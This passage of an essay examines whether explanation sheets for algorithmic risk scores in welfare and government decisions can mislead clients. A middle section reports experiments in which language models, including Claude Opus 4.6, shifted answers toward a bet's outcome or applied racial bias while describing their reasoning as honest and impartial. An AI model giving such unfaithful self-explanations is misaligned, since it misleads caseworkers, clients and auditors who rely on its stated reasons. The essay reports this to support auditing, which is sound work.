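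That reason passes all five tests. The family did stay in a shelter, the county is allowed to count it, and both the worker and the client can check it. It also affected the outcome, since without it the family would have had 28 points, below the 30 needed for a visit. But without the address, the family would have had only 25. The client is given an acceptable reason and doesn't learn that her address counted for twice as much. If she had been told only that the family was flagged, she would at least have known that she hadn't been given a reason.

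Good reasons are persuasive, which makes this more dangerous. ALGOPOL (2021), a research project on algorithms in the Dutch police, describes software that advises people whether to report a suspected online fraud. Of the people it advised not to file a report, 72% filed one anyway. A researcher then added a specific justification to the advice, such as that the police had listed the shop as trustworthy. In her experiment, the share who still filed a report fell to 9.4%. Nothing suggests that these justifications were false, but people at home would have struggled to tell if they had been.

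The US Social Security Administration already uses software that shapes the official reasons for decisions. Staff who assess new disability claims must use its Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, which takes them through screens and required fields and produces a standard explanation from their answers. Judges rely on that explanation if the claimant appeals. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, argues that if the software has no place for a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation will leave it out, and a court will have no reason to ask why it is missing.

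His main example is a change that stopped staff from "inadvertently" basing a decision on one rule. That may have been a sensible correction, and he gives no case in which an examiner's real reasons differed from the recorded ones. His example from immigration enforcement is stronger. The agency removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment software could make, and one study estimated that this halved the number of people released. Anyone reading a detainee's file afterwards would see the recommendation but not that "release" had been removed as an option.

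### When a language model writes the reasons

An agency might ask a language model to turn a family's records into a readable sheet. Recent experiments suggest that the agency shouldn't trust the model's account of its own reasons. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate was above or below a threshold.

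In one example, the good cause would get the money if Claude Opus 4.6 gave a figure below 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows estimates of 54 million, 52.6 million, 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. Throughout, the model repeatedly described its answer as honest and unaffected by the bet, so anyone who believed that reasoning would have been misled. Qwen models were more likely to be open about aiming for the good cause. Betley and colleagues warn that some of their tasks are artificial, that many of the biases are small, and that they didn't test high-stakes decisions in real use.

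*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a task closer to a caseworker's. Models had to decide how far to trust another participant's report about the colour of a chip. Given identical reports, they treated the report as worthless in 17% of sessions when it came from a white schoolboy and in 77% when it came from a Black one. The models justified this as impartiality, for example by stating that they had not used the boy's race or age. A caseworker who read that justification in a file would probably be reassured.

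Both experiments show that a fluent, principled explanation is poor evidence of what produced an answer, though neither involved a model explaining a risk score. The risk of a misleading explanation is smaller if the language model only rewords facts that another program has taken from the formula. Someone would still have to check that the model hadn't left out an awkward fact or made an uncertain one sound definite.

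### Testing the sheet

The agency can deal with the hidden address by entering only the listed reasons into the formula and checking whether the family still qualifies. In the mother's case, the call and the shelter stay bring her to exactly 30 points, so the sheet is sufficient. The other family reaches only 25, so the agency has to disclose on its sheet that something else was needed. The county shouldn't use the address if it isn't willing to disclose it.

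This test won't catch a formula that uses other facts as a stand-in for the address. To catch that, the agency has to compare its wrongful flags across neighbourhoods and groups, as Amsterdam did. Even then, people can disagree about what counts as fair. Lighthouse Reports found that when Amsterdam evened out one measure of wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, the gap on another measure grew.

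An outside auditor can also change one fact in a case and keep everything else the same, as in the language model experiments. If a new address moves a family off the list but the reasons on its sheet stay the same, the sheet is incomplete. Telling the software to be fair does not replace this test. Arnold and colleagues found that warning models to be careful made them discard even more reports. Scoring the models' trust against what turned out to be true helped much more. However, the auditor needs access to the model and can check only a sample of cases.

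Staff also need a way to depart from the standard reasons. The software should let them write "none of these" or "I don't know", and the agency should publish any change that removes an option, which is close to what Talbert recommends. Busy workers will often accept the software's suggestion, so an empty box is weak evidence that they agree with it. A client should also be able to see the records behind the sheet. Kersing (2026) quotes a Dutch welfare client, Ceylan, who wants access to "files, notifications, notes", and everything else the municipality knows about her. Anyone who suspects that an agency has chosen its reasons selectively will want the same, although the agency may have to remove other people's details first.

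Staff with a bare list already guess at reasons, and a defender of justification sheets could cite this in the sheets' favor. But two workers may guess differently, and clients who compare notes will notice. A misleading sheet is harder to catch because it gives all 100 families the same kind of answer, under the county's name. If an agency won't let outsiders test the reasons on the sheet, it should give its staff a plain flag and an honest script instead.
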